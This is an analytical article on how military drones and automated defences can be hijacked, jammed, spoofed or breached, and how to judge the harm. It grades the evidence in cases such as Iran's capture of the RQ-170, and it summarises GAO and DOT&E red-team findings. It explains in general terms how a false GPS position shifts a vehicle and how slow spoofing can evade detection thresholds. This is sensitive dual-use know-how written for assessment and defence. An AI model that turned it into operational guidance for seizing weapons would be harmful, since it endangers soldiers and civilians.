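# Cyber-hijacking of military autonomous systems: judging the harm from drone takeover, data theft and disabled defences

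## Military autonomous systems and the ways they can be compromised

A military autonomous system is a military vehicle, weapon or defence whose own software carries out some of its tasks, with or without human supervision. The system also includes the links, control station and support networks. Examples include surveillance drones, armed drones, robot boats, ground robots and automated air defences. Because these systems rely on software and radio, an adversary can sometimes harm their owner without firing a shot, by listening in, sending false information, cutting the radio links or breaking into the computers that support them. A system is compromised when an adversary reads, alters or blocks anything in it that the owner meant to protect. A takeover is a compromise in which the adversary at least partly decides where the machine goes or what it does.

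The harm from a compromised military autonomous system can range from a lost afternoon of video to deaths. Anyone judging a compromise, whether in a command, a ministry or a newsroom, needs to establish what the adversary gained, work out which harms follow, compare those harms on one scale and choose protections against the worst. The first step is to understand the system's parts, because an intruder in a camera poses very different problems from one in an update server.

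### The parts of a system

This section uses a medium-sized armed surveillance drone as its example. MacKenzie and Kanellos (2021) point out in *Cyberspace Operations*, a survey for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, that small amateur drones and large military ones share the same basic components. Ground robots, boats and automated air defences also need most of these components.

The vehicle consists of an airframe, engine, payload, weapons and a flight controller, the computer that takes in sensor readings and drives the motors and control surfaces. Firmware, the low-level software that connects this hardware to higher-level programs, runs the flight-control routines and executes commands from the ground. A flaw in it can therefore affect performance and safety as well as security, as *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) explains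 for civilian drones. According to MacKenzie and Kanellos, many drones can also store up to 30 days of continuous surveillance data, so whoever captures the aircraft may also obtain a month of recordings.

People and software use sensor data to decide what to do. Cameras and radar take in signals from outside the vehicle, so an attacker can feed them false ones. Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, which makes them much harder to manipulate from outside, but their errors accumulate and need regular correction from an external source. The navigation receiver usually provides that correction by calculating position and time from satellite signals such as GPS. A false signal can cause the vehicle to steer itself somewhere its owner did not choose.

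The command link is the radio or satellite connection that carries orders to the machine and reports back; video often travels on a separate link. When the command link drops, a failsafe takes over, which is the behaviour the owner programmed for when the machine loses its link or its position. In many drones, the failsafe first tries to regain contact and then flies the drone to a preset point. Links often fail without enemy action. MacKenzie and Kanellos cite a 2009 report that attributed 15 percent of US Army unmanned aircraft accidents to communications failures. They add that an adversary who wants to capture a drone will plan around the failsafe, so the owner has to protect this predictable safety feature too.

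The control station, at the other end of the link, consists of the computers and screens people use to plan, supervise and command the machine. It stores routes, target lists and passwords that an adversary can target, but an adversary can also attack the people inside without touching the drone. In Ukraine, signals intelligence located drone operators, and mortar fire then caused casualties among them.

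Onboard autonomy software keeps the vehicle on course, plans routes and, in some systems, recognises targets. Maintenance and update networks on the ground load new software, maps and encryption keys and collect fault reports. Zeniewski, in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*, warns that even well-protected aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 can be vulnerable if an adversary compromises their firmware updates, ground stations or supply chains. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, used a fictitious aircraft to illustrate how many of a weapon's functions depend on software. Lawfare's *Summary* of the study lists 12 types of vulnerable software system on that aircraft, including maintenance and targeting.

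| Part | If an adversary reads it | If an adversary alters it | If an adversary blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and stored data | Recordings and design details leak | Tampered hardware or firmware flies on the next mission | The vehicle crashes or stays on the ground |
| Sensors | The adversary sees what the operators see | People and software act on a false picture | The vehicle loses sight of its surroundings or target |
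| Navigation receiver | Logged positions reveal routes and bases | The vehicle goes to the wrong place | Position errors grow as inertial sensors drift |
| Command link | Orders, reports and transmitter locations leak | The vehicle carries out false orders | The failsafe starts |
| Control station | Plans and passwords leak | Operators act on false data, or the adversary gives the orders | Every vehicle under that station loses its crew |
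| Onboard autonomy software | The adversary learns what the software recognises and misses | The software chooses a wrong route or target | The vehicle needs its operator or its failsafe |
| Maintenance and update networks | Faults and software versions across the fleet leak | One false update reaches many vehicles | Known faults stay unrepaired |

Some forces now also use software that coordinates many individual machines. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and allied intelligence, helps units tell friend from foe and keeps drones out of each other's way. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and directs other weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Whether or not that is right legally, it makes sense to treat such software as a weapon when assessing a compromise,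 because false data in it could send many drones to the wrong place even if the drones themselves were untouched and working correctly.

### Degrees of autonomy

The effect of blocking a command link depends on what the machine can do without it. Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets US policy, categorizes weapons by the human role in choosing targets.

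A remotely operated vehicle has an operator elsewhere actively controlling it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which has a human "in the loop", may steer itself but engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon with a human "on the loop" selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The directive exempts some of these supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for an operator to handle. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" acts alone after launch.

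A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself while a person makes every decision to fire, so it is more useful to ask which tasks continue without the link than how the drone is labelled. Labels can also depend on procedure. The directive counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics meant to ensure that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An adversary who moves the munition or changes its timing defeats that procedure without disabling the seeker. Even specialists use the terms loosely. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as "fully autonomous" in the same passage that says no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a vehicle. The official categories may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

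Militaries want more autonomy partly because the command link is vulnerable. CSIS calls this link "the tether" and describes most drones, ground robots and robot boats as scrap once electronic attack, terrain or distance cuts it. A machine that can finish its task alone removes that weakness, but it relies more heavily on its sensors, navigation and software, with fewer people able to notice when something looks wrong. Autonomy can also push attacks earlier. MacKenzie and Kanellos reason that an adversary would have to plant malicious software in an autonomous drone before take-off to give it a new flight path. That is too strong a claim for a drone that still navigates by satellite, since false signals can reach it in the air, but it explains why depots and suppliers become more important as drones depend less on pilots.

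Supervised weapons have both problems to some degree. Their software chooses targets, and to stop them, the operator often relies on a link that an adversary may be able to block. US policy requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to break off or ask the operator for more input. If the link is lost, the weapon can only break off. That protects bystanders, but when a missile defence system is under attack, it may also be what the attacker wants.

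### Jamming, spoofing and intrusion

Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*, a lexicon entry from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, specifies noise on the same frequency band as the targeted system. One definition in the *jamming* entry of the glossary from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes reducing the signal's effective use without blocking it entirely. Accidental interference affects a receiver in the same way, and *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes it from jamming only by intent. A lost signal is therefore poor evidence of an attack until someone finds the transmitter or rules out other causes.

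Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. NIST distinguishes two types of satellite navigation spoofing. One makes the receiver mismeasure when transmissions arrive, and the other sends it false data. In both cases, the receiver can keep reporting a position even though it is wrong, which makes spoofing harder to notice than jamming.

Intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer, whether on the vehicle, in the control station or in a support network. An intruder may copy or change files, issue commands or stop a program from running. Unlike jamming, which ends when the noise stops, malicious code can remain after the intruder has gone, and the owner may have to check every machine that shared a network with the infected one.

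Armed forces traditionally class jamming and spoofing as electronic warfare, the contest over the radio spectrum, and intrusion as cyber operations, which work through computer code. The two overlap most plainly when a force transmits code by radio into an enemy network. The Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019) explains that the network need not be on the internet, and the US Air Force's EC-130H aircraft, which normally jams radars and communications, has sent code to wireless devices this way. The same overlap appears in classifications of attacks on drones. ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), a university study that the US aviation regulator sponsored, lists jamming under both network attacks and hardware attacks. When judging harm, what the adversary could read, alter or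 block matters far more than how the attack is classified, and readers cannot tell this from the word "hacked" in a news report.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has three standard terms for what a system's owner can lose. GAO defines confidentiality as limiting information and access to authorised users and purposes, integrity as ensuring that unauthorised users do not modify or delete information, and availability as ensuring that authorised users can get the information and services they need. For a military system, integrity means that data and orders stay correct, and availability means that the system works when needed.

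Data theft compromises confidentiality, and disabling a defence compromises availability. Takeover chiefly compromises integrity, because the machine acts on orders or position data that its owner did not supply. In an office network, any of these attacks may harm only information, but most weapons are cyber-physical systems, in which computing directly moves or controls physical things. A false number in a flight controller can make an aircraft turn or dive, and GAO warned that an attack on a weapon could lead to loss of life.

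One incident can compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. An adversary might steal a password, use it to redirect a drone and deprive a patrol of its lookout. Each property also needs different protection. Encrypting a drone's stored video keeps a captor from watching it, but MacKenzie and Kanellos note that encryption does not stop anyone from overwriting or deleting the data. An owner who reports that the data was encrypted has therefore addressed only confidentiality.

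### Severity, likelihood and the seven questions

Severity is how bad the result of a compromise would be, and likelihood is how probable the compromise is. GAO treats cybersecurity risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. Threat and vulnerability mainly affect likelihood, while consequences are severity. The Department of Defense directive likewise requires designers to minimise both the "probability and consequences" of failures, which it defines to include cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Formal rating schemes require separate estimates of severity and likelihood before combining them.

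People who combine likelihood and severity too early tend to lose sight of severity. GAO reviewed security tests of US weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Authorized testers playing the adversary, known as a red team, took control of systems with relatively simple tools and worked largely undetected. Program officials still believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the results as unrealistic. They may have been right about particular tests, but their objection concerned how likely such an attack was, not what would happen if an enemy carried it out in war. Likelihood can also change quickly, with a leaked password or a software repair, whereas severity depends mostly on what the machine carries, where it operates and who relies on it.

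An estimate of severity still needs to specify the situation, because the same loss of control can cause less harm over open sea than over a town. Asking seven questions about every harm keeps the estimate concrete. The examples are hypothetical.

1. Physical injury: could anyone be hurt or killed? An armed drone under false orders strikes a friendly position.
2. Mission loss: what task fails? A convoy sets out without the drone that was to watch the road.
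3. Number of machines: how many does the compromise affect? A false signal diverts one boat, while a bad update stops every boat of that model.
4. Duration: how long does the harm last? A jammed link returns within minutes, but a stolen design stays stolen.
5. Time until noticed: how long does the owner carry on unaware? A blank screen is obvious at once, and a slightly altered map may go unseen for weeks.
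6. Further attacks made possible: what can the adversary do next? A copied patrol schedule tells an ambush party where to wait.
7. Risk of escalation: could the incident start or widen a conflict? A diverted drone crosses a border and the neighbouring government takes it for an attack.

Escalation is the easiest of these to leave out, because it depends on how other governments respond, which examining the machine cannot show. An adversary might want to cause an accident more than to capture the aircraft. In June 2026 US Senator Gallego's office published his questions to the defense secretary, including whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts to provoke or exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to weaken American rights to foreign bases and airspace. The question is not evidence that anyone has tried, but if someone did, the United States could lose the use of an airfield over a crash that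 injured nobody and destroyed one cheap drone.

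## Establishing what an attacker gained

An assessor has to know what happened in an incident before answering the seven questions about it, and this is rarely clear from early reports. The evidence may be only a missing aircraft, a video on social media and statements from two governments that both have reasons to mislead. From this the assessor has to work out what the adversary read, altered or blocked, and how good the evidence is for each. It is easy to confuse "the drone landed in enemy territory" with "the enemy landed the drone", but the second is much worse for the owner and usually much harder to establish.

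### A scale of evidence

Public evidence of a compromise can be sorted into four grades, from strongest to weakest: a demonstration in a test, an admission by the owner, an attribution by a government and a claim by the attacker.

A demonstration requires carrying out the attack on the real system or a close equivalent and keeping records that others can check, as university researchers did at White Sands in 2012 when they misled a small civilian drone with false navigation signals. This is the best evidence that an attack can work, but it does not establish that an adversary used the attack anywhere else, which is harder to show.

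An owner's admission is credible because it is embarrassing. American officials gained nothing by conceding in 2009 that outsiders could intercept video from their drones. But owners tend to admit what is already visible and may not know the rest, so an admission establishes only the minimum that an attacker gained. Silence or a denial is weak evidence that the attacker gained nothing, since armed forces often refuse to discuss real losses.

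When a government names the attacker, it usually relies on secret intelligence. It may well have better information than outsiders, but it may also prefer to blame an enemy rather than its own maintenance crews, or want to justify retaliation. The attribution deserves more weight when the government produces physical evidence, or when governments with different interests reach the same conclusion.

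An attacker can benefit from claiming a successful intrusion even if the claim is false. The owner may ground a fleet or spend weeks searching its networks, and the public may become alarmed. The claim is more credible if the attacker releases something that only an intruder could have obtained and an independent expert checks it.

An assessor should grade the evidence for each claim about an incident separately, because there can be excellent evidence that a machine is missing but poor evidence of how it went missing.

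### Rival explanations

A takeover can look like something more ordinary. Before accepting one, an assessor should try to rule out the alternatives:

- Malfunction: a failed engine, sensor or program brings the machine down or sends it off course. The wreck, the maintenance records and similar faults in other machines of the same type can reveal this.
- Operator error: someone enters a wrong destination or failsafe setting, and the machine correctly follows it. The control station's log of commands should contain the mistake.
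- Plain jamming or accidental interference: a signal disappears and the failsafe starts. Even if an adversary caused this, the adversary may never have steered the machine. Other receivers in the area often lose the signal at the same time.
- Gunfire or a missile: the machine comes down with holes or burns that an inspection can find.
- An unrelated infection: malicious software turns up on a nearby computer but played no part in the loss. In October 2011 the press reported a keystroke-recording virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews fly drones. Iran captured an American drone two months later, but the timing alone does not connect the two.
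- Fabrication: the published footage is old or comes from a different machine.

A takeover can leave traces that these alternatives do not, such as a command in the vehicle's log that nobody at the control station sent, or a satellite position that drifts away from the inertial sensors' estimate. The log is stored on the vehicle, so if the adversary keeps the wreck, the owner has only what the vehicle transmitted before its link failed.

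People also make the opposite mistake and take an attack for a malfunction, so a finding of malfunction needs evidence too. In one test that GAO reviewed, the red team rebooted a weapon system, which briefly kept it from doing its job. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In other tests, the system logs recorded the red team's activity, but the operators did not read them.

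### The capture of the RQ-170

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA was flying from Afghanistan, and Iran showed it on state television with little visible damage. American officials first said a drone had been lost over western Afghanistan, then acknowledged that it belonged to the CIA and had come down in or near Iranian airspace. On December 12 President Obama said the United States had asked for it back, in effect admitting that Iran had it.

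How Iran captured the drone is much less clear. The most detailed Iranian account, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, comes from an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists jammed its communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then supplied false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, the Iranians never needed to break into the command link. He also said the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside, and that banners covered the landing gear on television for this reason.

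His story fits the nearly intact airframe and the banners, but so would a hard landing after a breakdown, since Iran would have had the same reason to hide the damage. Two statements about what was technically possible are not evidence about this flight. An Iranian general had boasted in September 2011 that Iran could divert GPS-guided missiles with false data, and Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that doing something similar to a drone was "certainly possible", if not easy.

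American officials blamed a malfunction, but they could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought its condition ruled out engine or navigation failure, leaving either an electronic or cyber attack or a glitch in the command-and-control system. His argument depends on the drone having landed in one piece, but some US officials said it had broken into three pieces on impact and that Iran had reassembled it and painted over the damage.

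Several outside experts doubted the engineer's account. In TechCentral.ie's *Spy drone GPS spoofing claims doubted by security analysts* (2011), John Pescatore, a Gartner analyst who had worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA), called the attack possible but not plausible, because Iran would have needed detailed knowledge of the drone's software. He thought it more likely that command and control had simply failed, or that the drone had been jammed and its failsafe had not worked. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the story and cited an unnamed US official who had called it "ludicrous", but this anonymous denial is no better as evidence than the engineer's anonymous claim.

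The technical objections are stronger. Military GPS receivers can use an encrypted signal, which an adversary without the key can jam but cannot forge. The adversary could in principle rebroadcast the genuine signal after a delay, but would have much less control over the position the receiver calculates. American aeronautical engineers also pointed out that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation and uses GPS secondarily. That would help the navigation software reject a sudden false position, but it would not make the drone immune, because inertial navigation still needs outside correction.

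One conjecture is that jamming drowned out the encrypted military signal and the receiver fell back on the civilian one, which Iran could have counterfeited without a key because its format is public. Ira Winkler, who writes on espionage, made the related point to TechCentral.ie that when signals are not encrypted, whoever has the strongest transmitter wins. That is true in general, but this receiver's design is not public, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted an unencrypted signal over hostile territory. The conjecture also does not answer Pescatore's objection about software. According to the engineer, Iran had learned from simpler American drones that it had captured or shot down, and had been watching drone flights since 2007. It is unclear whether that was enough for a stealth aircraft of a different design.

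On this evidence, it is plausible that Iran jammed the drone, but its claim to have controlled it is unproved. If the drone broke down, the United States lost one aircraft and its secrets. If Iran steered it, the harm was much greater, because the United States also had to worry about every other drone that navigated the same way. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said on December 13 that surveillance flights over Iran would "absolutely" continue, which could mean that he disbelieved the Iranian account or thought the flights were worth the risk.

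| Statement | Main public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had the drone | US officials acknowledged the loss, and the president asked for its return | Admission by the owner |
| Iran jammed its command link | The engineer's account, which some outside experts found plausible | Claim by the attacker |
| Iran steered it with false GPS positions | The engineer's account | Claim by the attacker |
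| Iran extracted its stored data | Statements by the Revolutionary Guards and a video that Iran released in 2013 | Claim by the attacker, with an exhibit |
| Iran built a flying drone modelled on it | Israel shot down an Iranian drone in 2018, and an Israeli general described it | Attribution by a government |

The evidence for copies of the drone improved with time. In April 2012 the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had extracted all the drone's data and were building a replica. American officials doubted that Iran could reproduce the technology. They also doubted that much intelligence remained on board, because the designers had taken precautions against such a loss. Iranian television showed a supposed copy in May 2014, but people familiar with the original judged it a static mock-up. Iran claimed a successful test flight that November, and in 2016 Iranian media reported a similar-looking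 drone, the Saegheh, that could carry four precision-guided bombs.

In February 2018 Israel shot down a Saegheh. Israeli media reported that its design was largely based on the RQ-170, and Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli air force described it as quite advanced and said it emulated Western technology. Iran had therefore gone from a mock-up to a working aircraft in about four years. The resemblance does not establish whether Iran also copied the sensors, software or radar-absorbing materials, since engineers can imitate an aircraft's outline without understanding what is inside. Iran would have had the same airframe to study whether the RQ-170 was hijacked or malfunctioned.

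### The Handala claim

A recent police case raises the same problem, with even less evidence. In June 2026 the Iran-linked hacker group Handala announced that it had breached FBI drones. AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones* quoted its claim to have had access "for months" to "every image and every suspect" that the drones recorded. Handala also published photographs and footage that it said came from the drones.

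The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremist groups, disputed this. It traced one of the videos to a software company's promotional film from December 2024 about a US police department that used drones to survey tornado damage. One false video does not prove that no breach took place, because a group with real access could still pad its announcement, but nobody should accept the remaining images without checking where each came from. Handala had also claimed in March to have hacked the email account of the FBI's director, and published personal photographs with the claim. Even if that claim was true, hacking an email account would not show that Handala had also hacked a drone.

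Handala also implied more than it claimed. It said it had seen the drones' images, which would be a loss of confidentiality. It then warned World Cup organisers that a drone might end up in a team's bus, suggesting that it could fly the drones too. An assessor who accepted the whole statement would have had to plan for an attack on a stadium. The claimed theft of images, if true, would have been serious for the people under surveillance, but it would not have enabled Handala to fly the drones.

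### What testers gained in GAO's review

Official weapon tests avoid the problem of attribution because the red team knows what it did. The tests that GAO reviewed in 2018 are now old, but its review describes the results in unusual detail. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

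The message about the quarters was a joke, but a team able to put it on the screen might also have been able to display something believable, which could affect how long the owner takes to notice an intrusion. Detection was poor in these tests. One red team worked for several weeks undetected, and another escaped notice despite being deliberately "noisy". On one system the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Recovery could also be hard. In one case the operators needed outside help to restore their system.

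A red team took control of one system through weaknesses that an earlier assessment had identified. The program had corrected only 1 in 20 of the weaknesses from that assessment. Program officials said they had a solution but for some reason had not applied it, and they blamed a contractor.

GAO's review shows that testers took over at least one major US weapon system. It does not support the claim that a hacker can take over an American drone in a day, because GAO withheld the names of the weapons and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was uncrewed. GAO also warned that its examples did not apply to all weapons and that developers might have repaired the flaws before fielding the systems.

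### The fiscal 2025 test results

The Pentagon's weapons test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports publicly to Congress every year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 30, 2025. The office judged the survivability of 12 systems, roughly their ability to withstand attack, including cyberattack, and continue the mission. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the shortfalls. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 40 of 132 survivable, or 30 percent. The higher share in FY 2025 does not establish a trend, because 12 systems are too few and the office tests different weapons each year.

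Public reports give few test results for uncrewed aircraft. The US Navy is developing one, the MQ-25 Stingray, to refuel fighters from aircraft carriers. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* reports that the office had approved no operational test plan and had too little data to judge survivability. The Navy had proposed to rely on earlier flights of a Boeing-owned prototype. DOT&E rejected these as inadequate, partly because the later aircraft has different communications, a different network architecture and another company's ground station. Even a thorough cyber test of the prototype would have examined links and computers that the fleet will not use.

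The larger MQ-4C Triton, a maritime surveillance drone, has been in service since 2023. According to DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, the Navy has since fielded five newer configurations without operational testing of their effectiveness or suitability. A first assessment of how the Triton would survive in contested cyberspace appears only in a classified report from May 2025. The Navy may therefore know a good deal about the Triton's weaknesses, but the public cannot tell whether the findings were good or bad.

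Air Launched Effects was a US Army program for small drones that fly ahead of helicopters to find threats, act as decoys or disrupt communications. The Army wanted the drones to divide tasks among themselves and work without an operator directly intervening. It cancelled a demonstration planned for the summer of 2024 because the technology was immature, and DOT&E reported that year that it could not make even a preliminary assessment of survivability. In July 2025, DOT&E removed the program from oversight after the Army moved to a successor on a faster purchasing track. As a result, there are no public cyber test results for a drone meant to operate with very little supervision.

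Automated defences have had more testing, though often one piece at a time. The Army assessed the cyber survivability of the launcher and missile magazine of a new air defence system, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, but not of a whole platoon with its radar, command centre and network, so DOT&E could not determine whether the system would survive cyberattack. The Army deployed prototypes to South Korea the same year. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists cyberattack among the top five challenges for the national missile defence system. The Missile Defense Agency tested the cyber defences of two of its radars during the year, but DOT&E still lacked enough data on how the whole system would hold up.

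Testing the parts separately can miss the worst weaknesses. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which mostly examines military commands and their networks during exercises, found that connections between systems magnify the risk from a local flaw and that shared cloud services had concentrated risks from several missions. In nine of the more than 70 events the program supported in fiscal 2025, teams tested whether an intruder could physically enter military sites. They found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder reach the computers inside.

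The program also observed that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. Either better defences or weaker red teams could explain this. The office wrote that the teams needed more resources, and DOT&E had already reported in fiscal 2022 that shortages of people and money limited its tests against teams playing nation-state adversaries. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had still caused critical mission disruptions.

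Incident counts need similar care, because a rise can mean better detection. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team tests in fiscal 2025 because their crews were noticing more of what the red teams did. DOT&E credited the defence teams on board and the responses they had prepared in advance.

Future reports may contain less information. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, GAO found in June 2026 that a reorganisation had cut DOT&E's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programs, or programs in fields where they lacked expertise, and gaps had appeared in electronic warfare, the subject needed to judge jamming and spoofing. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had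 defended the cuts, saying they removed redundant work and saved $300 million a year.

The office also removed 90 programs from its oversight list, some because the military had cancelled or merged them, so a weapon may disappear from the annual report for reasons unrelated to its security. It is unclear whether the removals made up about half the list or closer to a third. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programs in May 2025, before the removals, but DOT&E gives the same number for September 30, 2025, which may be how many remained.

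### Why permitted tests mislead in both directions

Some officials dismissed the test results in GAO's review, with some reason, because they said the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have, or had asked the program office for design details. A red team that starts with a valid login or physical access to the equipment skips work that might take an enemy years, or that an enemy might never complete. One weapon in the review kept out unauthorised remote users but failed against insiders and visitors with physical access. A report that testers broke into it would be accurate, but an enemy on another continent would still need to get near it.

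Test organisations and NSA officials rejected the complaint, replying that real adversaries are not limited by a tester's deadline or budget. They said that giving the red team information stands in for the research a capable adversary would do first. This argument is persuasive for a major weapon that a hostile state has reason to study, but less so for a cheap drone that will be obsolete in a few months, because an enemy may never do that research.

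Testers also work under restrictions that make a weapon look safer than it is. Most of the assessments in GAO's review lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Officials thought a determined adversary could spend months or years. Red teams look for the easiest way in and do not catalogue the others. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it, and another could not approach through classified networks. None of the tests covered counterfeit parts. DOT&E still listed networks that were off limits to cyber testers among the shortcomings of fiscal 2025 tests. In the exercises it assessed, commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact effects.

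These restrictions often have good reasons. In one of GAO's cases, the testers had to stop for safety after only scanning the system, and no commander wants a red team to crash a real aircraft. But because of the restrictions, a red team's failure is weaker evidence than its success. If the team gains full control, full control is possible from the access it started with, and the assessor can treat the worst effect it achieved as the minimum severity. The likelihood depends on whether an adversary could get the same access. If the team finds no way in during a week, an adversary with a year may still find one, and any effect the rules forbade the team to attempt remains untested.

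## Losing control of a single vehicle

An owner can lose control of a vehicle to very different degrees. In the mildest case, an adversary cuts the command link and the failsafe starts. A more capable adversary may push the vehicle off course, make it crash or steer it to a chosen place, such as an enemy runway. At the extreme, the vehicle carries out the adversary's orders as if they came from its owner, including orders to its weapons.

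This order ranks how much control the adversary has, and more control does not always mean more harm. A drone that crashes into a crowded street can do more harm than one an enemy lands intact in a field.

| Control lost | What the adversary needs, in general terms | What the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost, failsafe starts | Enough radio noise to drown out the link, or access to a computer that carries it | Video freezes and orders go unanswered, usually at once |
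| Pushed off course | A false position or sensor reading that the navigation software accepts | The camera shows the wrong ground, or nothing seems wrong |
| Made to crash | A false reading that upsets the flight controls, or the ability to stop a vital part | Sudden loss of the vehicle, which may look like a malfunction |
| Steered to a chosen place | A stream of false positions, and live knowledge of where the vehicle really is | The map may show a normal journey until the vehicle fails to arrive |
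| Commanded as if by its owner | Orders that the vehicle accepts as genuine, sent over the link or from a computer it trusts | The vehicle does things that nobody at the control station ordered |

The harm from a lost link depends heavily on the failsafe. If the drone flies home, its owner loses one mission, but if it lands where it is, the enemy may get it. Failsafes also create problems for people defending a site against drones. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a South Korean study of how to steer intruding drones away, points out that a jammed drone typically hovers or lands, which leaves any explosives at the place the defenders wanted to protect. Jamming the remote control also does little to a drone already following a preset route on autopilot.

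### How a false position moves a vehicle

An autopilot has no direct access to the vehicle's true position. It has an estimate, and it moves the vehicle until the estimate matches the point that the operator commanded. Call the error in the estimate *e*, so that the estimate equals the true position plus *e*. Once the autopilot has brought the estimate onto the commanded point, the vehicle's real location is:

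true position = commanded point − *e*

Suppose an operator orders a drone to hover over a bridge, and a false signal then shifts the drone's estimate of its position 100 metres north. The autopilot compensates by flying the drone to a point 100 metres south of the bridge. The map at the control station uses the same estimate, so it shows the drone over the bridge.

A constant error in a moving vehicle's reported position shifts its whole route by the same distance, while a growing error makes the vehicle drift. If the error grows northward by one metre every second, the vehicle drifts south at the same speed and is 600 metres off its route after ten minutes.

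The attack's effect depends on the error in the vehicle's estimated position, which can be smaller than the error in the satellite reading. Navigation software usually combines satellite positions with inertial sensors and other instruments, and it may give a suspicious reading little weight or reject it. A large, sudden shift is therefore easier to detect than a gradual one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, published in January 2026, warns that slow attacks imitate natural drift in the satellite position and can stay below a monitor's alarm threshold.

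Small false shifts in a drone's GPS position are even harder to detect. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS error can be just as large. A lone drone in open air is often safe despite such a shift, but one flying close to a building or other drones has less room for error.

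Spoofing can make a drone's mission fail even if the adversary never gains precise control. The UTM survey cites a case in which GPS spoofing disrupted the work of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. The example establishes only disruption, so it should not be counted as a hijacking.

### White Sands and the difficulty of steering

The best-known public test of GPS spoofing against a drone took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone this way.

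Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) report in *Drone Hack* that their target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long and similar to those that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, about 620 metres from the team's transmitter on a hilltop. The counterfeit signals matched the real ones so closely that the drone's receiver switched to them without interruption. The team then shifted the false position, and the drone moved the opposite way.

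In the last three captures, the team made the GPS receiver report that the drone was rising, and the drone dropped sharply. This worked even though the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, because its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to calculate height. A second sensor is therefore not enough to show that a drone is safe from spoofing, since safety also depends on how the software combines the sensor's data with GPS.

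The researchers described the drone as being in its "stock" configuration, but Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reported that the manufacturer equipped its drones with a mode for flying without GPS, and that this mode was off because the team wanted to test a drone that relied on GPS. The result is strong evidence about drones that depend on civilian GPS, but it does not show how the drone would have behaved with the mode on.

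The team controlled the drone in all three dimensions, but only for short periods, and a safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. Normally an autopilot corrects for gusts of wind by comparing the drone's position with its intended position. With a false position, the autopilot can't do this reliably, so the attacker has to make the corrections instead. That requires knowing the drone's true location to within metres at every moment, predicting how its flight controller will react and estimating where it was trying to go.

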